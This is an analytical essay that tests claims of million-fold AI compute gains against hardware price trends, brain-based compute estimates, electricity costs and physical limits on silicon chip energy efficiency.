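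Each part of that phrase adds a factor. By Nvidia's most generous count, the best single GPU had become a thousand times faster, so comparing one GPU of 2012 with a thousand H100s gives a million-fold gain without any improvement in software. Machine learning can add a large further gain by replacing the calculation itself. Huang's example was FourCastNet, an AI weather model that makes predictions 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional simulation. Weather forecasters do benefit from this, but the gain doesn't carry over to other programs, and most of it doesn't come from faster chips.

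Huang repeated the claim on an earnings call in February 2023, saying that Nvidia had made the processing of large language models a million times faster in a decade (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). As an example, he said that a job that once took "a couple of months" now takes about ten days. That is a sixfold speedup, so most of any million-fold gain must have gone into larger models and more data. He hoped to speed up AI "by another million x" over the coming decade through new chips, connections, systems, algorithms and models, according to another page of the transcript.

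Press coverage simplified this. PC Gamer's headline, *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*, presents a hope about processing speed as a prediction about the models, though the article says it "isn't clear" how anyone measures the gains.

Huang gives a lower, more careful figure in a transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang*. He hoped to double or triple performance every year for ten years "at scale, not at chip", and to cut cost and energy by the same factor. Ten years of doubling gives about 1,000-fold and ten years of tripling about 59,000-fold. Both fall well short of a million, although twenty years of doubling would reach it.

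The largest claim, "40 million times more compute in just ten years", is in the video narration in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of its March 2026 keynote. By the narration's own figures, the DGX-1 of 2016 had eight GPUs and a speed of 170 trillion FLOP/s, and the Vera Rubin system of 2026 has 72 GPUs and a speed of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The newer system is therefore about 21,000 times as fast, with nine times as many GPUs, each about 2,350 times as fast. Part of the gain per GPU comes from lower precision, if the newer figure counts FP4 operations, as Nvidia's figures for its previous generation did. The keynote doesn't explain the remaining factor of about 1,900, which would have to come from software, from connecting many more systems, or from a different way of counting.

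Software makes a large difference. In the same keynote, Huang showed that updated software had raised the output of one unchanged system from about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) per second to nearly 5,000. He also said that computing demand, which does not measure how fast chips improve, had grown a million-fold in two years. He reached that number by multiplying a 10,000-fold rise in the computing each task needs by a 100-fold rise in use, and called it "the feeling that we all have".

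Huang used to credit Moore's law with a 100-fold gain in a decade, but according to The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*, he has since compared the million-fold gain with only a tenfold gain from Moore's law. Moore's own pace gives a 32-fold gain in a decade.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, discussed the same number in a 2026 interview on the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers, summarised in digifella's *Jeff Dean on AI's Future* (2026). According to Summify's *What Happens After A 1,000,000x AI Compute Leap?*, Dean was extrapolating from someone else's statement that computing capability had grown a million-fold in ten years. He imagined that a second such gain might let AI design an aeroplane in five days, which now takes a large team several years. Software generated both summaries, and neither quotes Dean on the number, so they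 are weak evidence that he forecasts a million-fold gain.

A third account of Dean's remarks, by engineer-news, divides the past gain into factors of about 100 from Moore's law, hundreds to thousands from specialised hardware and hundreds from software. This division may be the site's rather than Dean's. The Moore's law factor is about three times too high for a decade of doubling every two years, and the hardware factor partly overlaps with it, because specialised chips also use the newer transistors.

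| Claim | Faster chips | More chips | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2022: a million-fold in the past ten years | GPUs | whole data centers | machine learning in place of older methods |
| Huang, 2023: another million-fold in the next ten | new processors | new systems and connections | new algorithms and models |
| Huang, in Wallstreetcn: two- to threefold a year | included | the main source | included |
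| Nvidia, 2026: 40 million-fold in ten years | about 2,350-fold per GPU | 9-fold per system | part of an unexplained 1,900-fold |
| Dean, 2026, as summarised | specialised chips | training spread over thousands of chips | more efficient models |

These claims may be roughly right about what a rich company can do with AI after ten years of heavy spending, but none of them concerns the speed or performance per dollar of a single chip. Extending them for another decade assumes that budgets and electricity supplies can keep growing too.

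### How much room physics leaves

The optimistic case can also start from the size of atoms. In 2021, when Nvidia's latest GPUs had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip industry's joint roadmap projected about a billion by 2028, a 20-fold gain. After that, the argument goes, engineers could build upward. Makers of flash memory already sold chips with 144 layers. A block of silicon 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres thick has room for 100 layers of logic, each 40 micrometres thick. At a billion transistors per square millimetre per layer, the block would hold

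900 mm² × 10^9 × 100 = 9 × 10^13 transistors,

or more than a thousand times as many as the H100's 80 billion.

Even this block would use far more atoms than necessary. It contains about 2 × 10^23 silicon atoms, or some two billion per transistor. A transistor on the 2028 roadmap would have a footprint about 120 atoms on a side. If engineers could fit it into a cube of that width and allow ten times the volume for wiring, it would need only about 20 million atoms, 100 times fewer. Cells store information in DNA with a few dozen atoms per bit, so physics permits much smaller devices than any factory makes.

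The first step of this argument is already failing. Even if N2's density matches the highest estimate, the gain TSMC promises by 2028 would bring its chips to less than 40% of the roadmap's billion.

A more basic objection is that the argument is based on transistor counts and leaves out energy. If each transistor in the block drew as much power as one in an H100, the whole block would need almost 800 kilowatts. Channels of cooling liquid inside the silicon might carry the heat away, as defenders of the argument suggest, but the electricity would still cost about $55 an hour at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Stacking saves some energy by shortening wires, but it does little to reduce the energy each transistor uses to switch, so FLOP/s per watt would rise far less than the transistor count.

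Critics of the 2021 argument held that GPUs had already reached this limit, so doubling density without improving efficiency would only produce more dark silicon. One critic put the chance of a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028 at about 65%, and the chance of a hundredfold gain at about 10%. Of the tenfold gain, roughly a factor of two would come from new manufacturing processes and a factor of five from better circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

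The defence was that GPUs run far past their most efficient speed. Doubling the power of a top desktop GPU adds much less than double the performance, and halving it loses little performance. A designer with twice as many transistors can therefore run all of them more slowly and at a lower voltage, the same trade that made two slow cores better than one fast core. But the voltage can't be lowered indefinitely, and the chips cost more because they use more silicon for the same work. Under a power limit, extra transistors still improve performance, but by much less than in proportion to their number.

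### The computing power that human-level AI might need

In her 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system with human abilities. She assumed that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a much slower rate than the industry's leaders used, and acknowledged that someone who knew hardware better could easily improve on this estimate. At her rate, performance per dollar rises 256-fold in twenty years and a million-fold in fifty.

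Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a similar rate in 2023 but drew a far more pessimistic conclusion. For an essay contest, they estimated a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would exist by 2043. They multiplied ten estimates to get this figure, including a 16% chance that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour per human worker replaced.

Their estimate of the need starts from the brain, and from Cotra's figure for it:

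1. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes a signal about once a second. If a signal counts as one operation, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to the speed of one H100. Cotra often allowed ten times as much.
2. Real nerve cells do more than add up signals. Beniaguev and colleagues had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one cell from the brain's cortex. This raises the estimate about 1,000-fold.
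3. A cell also computes when it decides not to fire. Since it can fire about 100 times a second, it makes that decision about 100 times as often as Cotra's count implies.

The result is 10^20 FLOP/s, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settled on a range of 10^20 to 10^21. Their range is at the top of the 10^15 to 10^21 range that Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had reached by comparing four methods.

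They assumed that an H100 does about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour, about half the lowest price on offer in May 2023. An AI that needs 10^20 FLOP/s would require 100,000 GPUs and cost $250,000 an hour, and one that needs 10^21 would cost $2.5 million. They said that costs must fall by at least five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, because that would bring the range down to between $2.50 and $25 an hour. They expected only one or two of the five orders of magnitude to come from cheaper computing, and hoped the other three or four would come from AI that needs less computing.

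The need matters far more than the hardware. The table applies their rental price to different needs:

| FLOP/s needed per human worker | Cost per hour, 2023 | Hardware 10 times better | Hardware 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 (Cotra's higher figure) | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10^18 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| 10^20 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 10^21 | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 |

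If Cotra's figure is right, 2023 hardware was already cheap enough. If the higher estimates are right, the cost would still be a hundred to a thousand times too high even after a hundredfold improvement.

Critics argued that the brain estimate overstated the computing power AI would need. It implied that reproducing the visual part of the brain would take millions of times more computing power than any AI project had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many measurable vision tasks. It also implied that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would behave like a brain of only about a thousand nerve cells. The critics saw a synapse's complexity as weak evidence of heavy computation, since its hundreds of proteins also have to build, maintain and change it. They put the odds that useful intelligence needs so much computation from each cell at about even, at best. They also objected that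 multiplying a chain of probabilities ignores the chance that a large surplus in one step makes up for a shortfall in another.

The two forecasters replied that critics had misstated their views. They did not think that an AI must simulate nerve cells precisely, or that GPT-3 should behave like a thousand of them. They expected AI to surpass the brain on more and more tasks. The brain was a starting point for a very uncertain estimate, and they gave an 80% chance that the computing power actually needed lies within a factor of 10,000 of it in either direction. They also replied that each of the multiplied probabilities already assumes success in the steps before it.

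Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also conceded much of the critics' point, writing that if human-cost AI exists by 2043, it will almost certainly be because it needs far less computation than the brain. An AI answering telephones, they argued, doesn't have to run a sense of smell or control a body, and it can learn from words instead of raw sensation. But engineers have rarely matched the efficiency of evolved systems such as muscles at the first attempt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could not justify more than about a 20% chance that such AI would need a thousandth of the brain's computation or less.

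The disagreement centres on that 20%, and later evidence favours the critics on at least part of it. In the 2026 keynote Huang said that AI agents assist every software engineer at NVIDIA. The rack he was selling to run such agents has a peak speed of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, under 4% of the lower brain estimate, and one rack serves many users at once. Useful mental work evidently does not need 10^20 FLOP/s per worker. The overall forecast could still turn out right, because assisting engineers is much easier than replacing nearly all workers.

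### The hardware forecast on its own

The forecast for hardware doesn't depend on the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared three generations of Nvidia's eight-GPU systems, with prices in 2023 dollars:

| | DGX-1 (V100) | DGX A100 | DGX H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
| Price | $183,000 | $226,000 | $349,000 |
| FP16 speed (quadrillion FLOP/s) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 16 |
| FLOP/s per dollar (billion) | 5.5 | 22 | 46 |
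| FLOP/s per watt (trillion) | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| Transistors per dollar (million) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Performance per dollar rose 4.1-fold in the first step and 2.1-fold in the second, which they read as a slowdown. They took the second step's rate, about 27% a year, as the current one. This is close to the 26% a year they quote from Epoch AI for 2006 to 2021. Over fifteen years, it gives about a 38-fold gain. They stopped at fifteen years because factories would need the last five years before 2043 to produce the chips in quantity.

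The apparent slowdown comes largely from how the table measures speed. Its figures for the A100 and H100 are doubled because they count operations the chips skip when a number is zero, which the V100 could not do. Without those skipped operations, performance per dollar roughly doubled from the V100 to the A100 and again from the A100 to the H100, or 27% a year over the six years. The chosen rate is therefore better supported than the argument for a slowdown.

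They finally forecast a 10-fold to 100-fold improvement in fifteen years. They expected density and clock speed to contribute less than before, and better chip design to contribute up to about sevenfold if it kept improving 50% every three years. They saw some room for better design, since an H100 has about 80,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock tick, or 160,000 if operations skipped because they involve zeros are not counted. But Google's fourth TPU, designed independently, was almost exactly as efficient as Nvidia's A100, made on the same generation of process, which suggested to them that both companies were running out of ideas.

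At the same yearly rates, performance per dollar would grow between about 20-fold and 460-fold over twenty years, with 120-fold growth at 27% a year. Cotra's assumption gives 256-fold growth, and Epoch AI's trend for all GPUs gives 280-fold. The optimist and the pessimists about AI timelines agree on hardware to within a factor of a few, and all of them expect a gain in performance per dollar thousands of times smaller than a million-fold.

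### The electricity bill

In 2023 electricity was a small part of the cost of AI computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to become the larger obstacle once chips got cheaper, and calculated the bill for an AI at the top of their range:

1. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load.
2. Other electronics in the system double this, and cooling doubles it again, to 2,800 watts.
3. At an average of half the maximum load, the figure is 1,400 watts.
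4. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 10 cents an hour.
5. An AI that needs 10^21 FLOP/s runs on a million H100s, so its electricity costs about $100,000 an hour.

That is 10,000 times the $10 an hour at which it would undercut well-paid office workers, and 100,000 times the $1 an hour at which it would undercut the world's median worker. The million GPUs would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, so a hundred million such AI workers would use about 10^17 watts. That is roughly as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the heat would make the planet uninhabitable.

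The cooling figure is too high for the best data centers. Google reports an overhead of about a tenth of the power its computers use. Using that figure would cut the bill nearly in half, but this hardly matters against a 10,000-fold gap. The brain estimate matters much more, since the bill is proportional to it. An AI that needs Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s runs on ten H100s and uses about $1 of electricity an hour.

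The hourly figures also imply a limit that does not involve the brain. Electricity accounts for 10 cents of the $2.50 hourly cost of an H100, or one twenty-fifth. If chips, buildings and staff were free and each operation used as much energy as now, performance per dollar would rise only 25-fold. A 100-fold gain, the top of the 2023 forecast, would require at least a fourfold improvement in energy efficiency. A million-fold gain would require at least a 40,000-fold improvement, unless electricity became much cheaper.

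Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought very cheap electricity nearly impossible by 2043. It would take a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, and customers would still pay for transmission lines and cabling. They gave less than a 1% chance to transistors that use 100,000 times less energy, because of the 60-millivolt limit on present transistors. Laboratory devices designed to beat that limit aimed for about a twofold saving.

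They considered better circuit design more promising. The sevenfold gain they projected from it would reduce energy as well as cost, and slower clocks might save another factor of two or more once electricity made up most of the cost. Even if designers somehow achieved a 100-fold gain, that would be 400 times less than a million-fold rise in performance per dollar requires. The rest would have to come from transistors that switch with less energy, and in 2023 other researchers calculated how far silicon can reduce that energy.

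## 2023: estimates of how efficient silicon chips can become

A chip's speed is its power multiplied by the number of operations it completes per joule. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and completes about 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per joule, which gives its peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If cooling limits a successor to 700 watts, it can run faster only if each operation takes less energy.

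Each FP16 operation on the H100 takes about 0.7 picojoules, or 700 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules). A million-fold gain in efficiency would cut that to 0.7 attojoules (aJ, 10^-18 joules). Whether chips can reach that depends on the minimum energy per switch and the number of switches per operation.

### The least energy a switch can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whatever its value was.

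1. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the bit falls by k_B ln 2.
2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of k_BT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary logic constantly erases information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which. Reversible computing aims to avoid such losses, but nearly all present chips incur them.

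A transistor that switched with only the Landauer limit of energy would be useless, because thermal noise would keep flipping it. An energy barrier separates its 0 and 1 states, and the chance that thermal noise carries it over a barrier of height E is p = e^(−E/k_BT), the same exponential that governs leakage. An error rate of p therefore requires a barrier of k_BT ln(1/p). With a barrier n times the Landauer limit, the chance of an error is 1 in 2^n.

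If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors has one chance of error per cycle of a 1.83 GHz clock, the chip has 1.5 × 10^20 chances of error per second. With energy barriers 10 times the Landauer limit, one in 1,024 of these would result in an error, which is more than 10^17 errors per second. Reducing this to less than one error per year would require barriers about 92 times the Landauer limit.

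*Power dissipation in spintronic devices*, a paper on magnetic switches, derives the same formula. According to the paper, a switch can reach the Landauer limit only through a complicated sequence of precisely timed steps. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the practical minimum at about twice k_BT ln(1/p). Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, use a round figure of 100 k_BT, or 0.4 attojoules. They note that AI programs could go below this figure because they tolerate some errors.

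A million-fold gain in FP16 efficiency would leave 0.7 attojoules for each operation, enough for fewer than two switches at 0.4 attojoules each. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes at least hundreds of switches, so the gain is out of reach for any chip that works by ordinary reliable switching.

### The 2023 estimate

Three researchers at Epoch AI tried to find out how far silicon could actually go. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the lowest energy at which a CMOS chip could perform one FP4 operation. They chose FP4 because low precision gives an optimistic bound. Their formula adds the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires between them:

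E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. The formula assumes that each switch also charges one wire of length L, with capacitance C per metre, to the supply voltage V. Charging and discharging the wire each dissipate half of L × C × V², so a full cycle dissipates L × C × V².

| Quantity | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
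| Energy per switch, Q (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 | 1.7 × 10^-19 |
| Switches (and wires) per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance, C (farads per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 | 6.3 × 10^-11 |
| Wire length, L (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Supply voltage, V (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.245 |

The middle values are geometric means (the square root of low times high), which suit ranges that span large factors.

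Earlier estimates of Q ran from about 3 × 10^-20 joules, about 10 times the Landauer limit, to about 6 × 10^-19 joules. Ho and colleagues extended the top of the range to 10^-18 joules.

For N they counted the transistors in a 4-bit multiplier. It has 16 AND gates of 6 transistors, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12, or 368 in all. They lowered this to 300, since engineers can usually save a few transistors by designing a circuit as a whole. In a typical chip only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any tick, which gives the low end of 30. At the high end all 300 switch, and control circuits add ten times that number. The H100's transistor count is consistent with that overhead. If a third of its transistors serve FP16, it has roughly 50,000 for each FP16 operation it completes per tick, about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

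Wire capacitance per metre has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads since at least 2007, according to the industry's roadmaps, and Ho and colleagues used this as their high estimate. Their low estimate assumes a tenfold reduction, which is generous. Better insulation between the wires could cut capacitance by a factor of about four at most. The best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacture, and thinner wires carry signals more slowly.

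They estimated wire length as a multiple of the gate pitch. If charging wires accounted for all of the H100's 700 watts, with a tenth of its transistors switching per clock cycle at 1 volt, each wire would be about 240 nanometres long, or five times a gate pitch of 48 nanometres. They used the same ratio for future chips and assumed that the smallest gate pitch would be between 2.5 and 38 nanometres.

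Present chips run at roughly 0.7 volts, and the 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap projects 0.6 volts for 2037. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage the 60-millivolt limit allows its on current to be only four times its off current, which is too little for complex logic. Studies of real circuits found that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because below that leakage adds more energy use than the lower voltage saves. The range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts covers these results.

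### Working out the middle of the range

The transistors use 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation. The wires use 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.245² = 5.5 × 10^-17 joules. The total is about 1.07 × 10^-16 joules (0.11 femtojoules), or 9.3 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues arrived at about half of that, 4.7 × 10^15. They drew each quantity at random from its range many times and took the geometric mean of the results. In most draws, one of the two terms is much larger than the other and sets the total. If the transistors use ten times their middle value of energy and the wires use a tenth of theirs, the total is about five times the middle total, even though ten times a tenth is one.

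The published table mistakenly gives the wires' range as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, which matches the formula only if the voltage is not squared. With the square, the range is 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The error does not seem to affect the main result of 4.7 × 10^15. Without the square, the middle values give 3.6 × 10^15, and random draws can only lower that, so the simulation could not have produced 4.7 × 10^15.

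Ho and colleagues divided the result by 16 to convert it to FP16, since a multiplier with four times as many bits needs about sixteen times the circuitry. This gives 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. They interpret this as a 50% chance that efficiency gains will stop before another 207-fold improvement.

### What the ceiling means for a million-fold gain

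The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation of the centre is about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold. A million-fold gain is about 4,800 times the central estimate, or 5.3 standard deviations above it.

The model's limits are stricter than that comparison suggests, because each quantity has a fixed range. At the most favourable values, an FP4 operation takes just under an attojoule, and the gain at FP16 is about 45,000-fold. No combination of the assumed values gives a million-fold gain. Comparing future chips at FP4 with the H100 at FP16, a kind of comparison Nvidia often makes between its products, raises the central estimate to about 3,300-fold, which is still 300 times too small.

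Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate of the ceiling, a 207-fold gain over the H100, around 2038. At the slower rate that Epoch AI measured in 2023, a doubling every three years, they would reach it in about 2045. Twenty years at the faster rate would be an 840-fold gain, which is within one standard deviation of the central estimate. So the ceiling may not slow efficiency gains much until the late 2030s, even though it rules out a million-fold gain.

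The ceiling also limits performance per dollar. In August 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and powering it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free and efficiency rose 207-fold, the same money would buy roughly 2,200 times as much computing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the 2023 estimate to set its own maximum at 100,000 times the H100's performance per dollar. That figure depends on assuming, among other things, that electricity falls to a tenth of its present price.

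Total compute could grow far more than chip efficiency. If a training run used as much energy in a year as the whole world did in 2021, chips at the FP16 ceiling could perform about 10^35 operations. That is about ten billion times the computing used to train GPT-4, a large OpenAI model released in 2023. Better chips account for only a factor of about 200 over the H100.

### Voltage, transistor size and wire length

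Ho and colleagues call their work a first pass, and some of their middle values are far from any chip a manufacturer has planned. The hand calculation makes it easy to see how much each value affects the result.

| Change to the hand calculation | Energy per FP4 operation (fJ) | Gain over the H100 at FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 410-fold |
| Wires 120 nm long instead of 49 | 0.19 | 230-fold |
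| Wires charged to 0.5 volts instead of 0.245 | 0.28 | 155-fold |
| Transistors with today's capacitance | 1.2 | 36-fold |
| All three changes | 5.4 | 8-fold |

The simulation gives half the hand figure in the first row, so the other gains probably err on the high side too.

The figure of 0.245 volts is less than half the voltage the newest processes are designed for. TSMC has tuned its N2 process for 0.5 to 0.6 volts, according to SemiWiki, and Lammers quotes TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap on the process's gains below 0.6 volts. Dally's test chip at Nvidia ran at 0.46 volts. Engineers could go lower, but only by making the chip much slower.

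The assumption about transistors matters most. Mamaluy and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Tennessee simulated a modern gate-all-around transistor and found a capacitance of about 64 attofarads and a switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules. That energy is around 200 times the middle value of Q and at least 30 times its high end. Lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts would cut the energy about eightfold. The rest of the reduction would require a much smaller transistor, with less than a twentieth of today's capacitance.

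A transistor's size can mean its gate length, which is the distance over which the gate controls the current, or its gate pitch, which also includes the contacts and insulation. Ho and colleagues allowed the gate to shrink to 0.5 nanometres, the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* similarly assumed that shrinking must end by 0.7 nanometres. These limits apply to any silicon object, and a transistor must be larger to work reliably. Shrinking the gate reduces the energy that holds the transistor in its state, until random heat can switch it. An article in Asterisk cites a 2015 paper that puts the minimum gate length for a reliable transistor at 4 to 5 nanometres, and the article predicts that chips will reach it by about 2030. Other materials might allow shorter gates. A team at Tsinghua University claims to have made a transistor with a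 0.34-nanometre gate from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but nobody mass-produces such devices.

By the rule of five that Ho and colleagues used, a gate of 4 to 5 nanometres implies a pitch of 20 to 25 and wires of 100 to 125 nanometres. Two industry forecasts come out close to that:

- Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reported that the roadmap's engineers expected the gate pitch to level off at 24 nanometres, which would make the wires 120 nanometres long.
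- SemiWiki projects a logic density of about 757 million transistors per square millimetre by 2034, or 5.5 times that of TSMC's N5. If wires shorten with the square root of the area per transistor, they would shrink from 240 to about 100 nanometres.

Manufacturers now plan to shrink the pitch less. The 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre for chip manufacturing, keeps it at 42 nanometres from the A10 process through A5, according to Tom's Hardware. The roadmap instead increases density by stacking parts, which saves energy mainly in the wires.

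The wire-length rule holds up better than its derivation. Ho and colleagues assumed 1 volt and attributed all of the H100's power to wires. At 0.7 volts, the same calculation gives wires twice as long. But Mamaluy and colleagues cite an estimate that wires account for at most about half of the energy, which would bring the length back to about the original figure or less.

Leaving out leakage also seems justified. A chip with 80 billion older flat transistors, each leaking 10 nanoamperes, would lose 520 watts. Fin-shaped transistors can leak about 50,000 times less, or about 0.01 watts per chip. Lowering the threshold voltage by 0.2 volts would increase this about 2,000-fold, to about 20 watts. That is still small compared with 700 watts, though chips built for speed start with higher leakage.

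### Memory traffic and other omissions

The formula includes only the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Ho and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted an upper bound on efficiency, but real programs also fetch numbers from memory. They list the current energy for reading one bit from DRAM, the memory chips beside the processor, as about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit FP16 number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than a hundred times the energy of one FP16 operation on the H100.

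The H100 must use each number it loads in about 580 operations to keep its cores busy. Loading these numbers takes about 0.14 picojoules per operation, a fifth of the chip's total. If the chip used no energy for anything else, its efficiency would rise only fivefold. At 207 times the H100's efficiency, each operation could use 3.4 femtojoules. Memory traffic alone would use all of that unless the chip used each number about 23,500 times, 40 times as often as now. This would take about 7 gigabytes of on-chip memory by the earlier formula for matrix multiplication, since the tables would have to be 40 times as wide.

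*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that a memory access uses about a thousand times as much energy as an on-chip operation, and notes that this gap has not narrowed as fast as logic has improved. Its figures describe chips of the 45-nanometre class and 64-bit accesses, so they overstate the energy per bit on an H100. Its conclusion still holds for the 2023 estimate. Much of the 207-fold gain has to come from better memory chips or from memory placed closer to the processor, and the formula covers neither.

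Ho and colleagues also limited their estimate to CMOS processors, which they defined as chips that store information as electric charge, calculate digitally, discard the energy of each switch and keep memory separate from logic. This definition excludes reversible, analog and optical computing, circuits that calculate inside memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. The 207-fold figure is therefore a limit on the present technology, and a successful replacement could exceed it.

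### Roadmaps and other estimates

Frank and Edwards (2023) reached a much lower figure in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. Using the 2022 industry roadmap, the IRDS, they found that the energy per switch would fall only about twofold by 2037. Perhaps another fourfold gain would remain before thermal noise became a problem, for about eightfold in all.

Their energy per switch is much higher because they include everything a logic gate has to drive. Wires, the gates that follow and the other parts of the cell raise the energy to 30 to 40 times that of a bare transistor. On the roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal levels off at about 0.2 femtojoules (200 attojoules) around 2030. That is about 560 times the 0.36 attojoules for one switch and its wire in the hand calculation above.

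Lower voltage explains part of the difference. Frank and Edwards found that conventional chips running at 0.245 volts would use about a sixth of the energy they would use at the end of the roadmap, which matches the square of the voltage ratio, 0.6 to 0.245. Combined with the roadmap's twofold gain, this gives a twelvefold gain. The rest of the 207-fold gain has to come from smaller transistors, shorter wires and less overhead for each operation.

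Frank and Edwards had a reason to favor a low ceiling, since they were arguing for reversible computing. But their figure is based on published industry plans, and it is a better guide to the transistor itself for the years up to 2037. Ho and colleagues instead estimate what silicon could do if engineers solved problems that they do not yet know how to solve.

The roadmap also shows how the energy limit would restrict speed. It projects that a chip of a given area could do 14.6 times as much work by 2037 if its power rose about eightfold. A 700-watt GPU would then draw 5,600 watts. To keep the power constant, a designer would have to slow a 3.18 GHz clock to 440 MHz, and the chip would be only twice as fast, in line with its twofold gain in efficiency.

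Neither figure includes better architecture, which has mattered as much as better transistors in the past. Frank and Edwards compared ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the fastest of 2022. Over those 25 years, speed grew about a million-fold without a change of basic technology. Frontier drew 25 times the power, so efficiency rose about 41,600-fold. They attribute a factor of about 200 to transistors and about 208 to architecture. Growth has since slowed. The average system on the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers improved about 460-fold per decade before 2013 and about 28-fold per decade after that.

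Some later estimates are even more pessimistic. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a floor for CMOS of about 100 femtojoules per operation, although it cites Ho and colleagues, whose central estimates are 0.2 femtojoules at FP4 and 3.4 at FP16. The floor cannot be 100 femtojoules at low precision, because Dally's test chip already used about 10 per 4-bit operation.

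Mamaluy and colleagues are more cautious. They estimate that the logic alone uses 100 to 5,000 femtojoules per digital multiply-and-add, because each one takes thousands of switchings, and argue that better switches cannot bring this far below 100. A US Department of Energy roadmap aims for a 100-fold gain in efficiency over the next decade and 1,000-fold over two decades. Mamaluy and colleagues expect such gains to require circuits that replace the thousands of switchings with a few transfers of charge. Their 100-femtojoule figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't contradict the test chip, but it is about 100 times the energy that the 2023 estimate implies for 8-bit operations.

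Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the most optimistic estimate. Its figure for present technology, a gain of about two orders of magnitude, comes from the 2023 estimate, so the paper doesn't confirm that estimate independently. It puts the total gain at about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or three million-fold, if chips approach the Landauer limit. This assumes ten erased bits per 8-bit operation and no margin for reliability. Allowing 100 k_BT per switch for reliability would cut the total by a factor of about 140, and counting 300 switches instead of ten erasures would cut it by another factor of 30, leaving a gain of less than a thousandfold.

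### How much of the room chips have used by 2026

Nvidia's B200, the main successor to the H100, performs about 2,500 trillion FP16 operations per second when it does not skip operations on zeros. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the power of chips in the B200's class at 1,000 to 1,200 watts. That gives 2.1 to 2.5 trillion operations per joule, or 1.5 to 1.8 times the H100's efficiency. In 2024 Epoch AI put the efficiency of Meta's AI chip, MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule.

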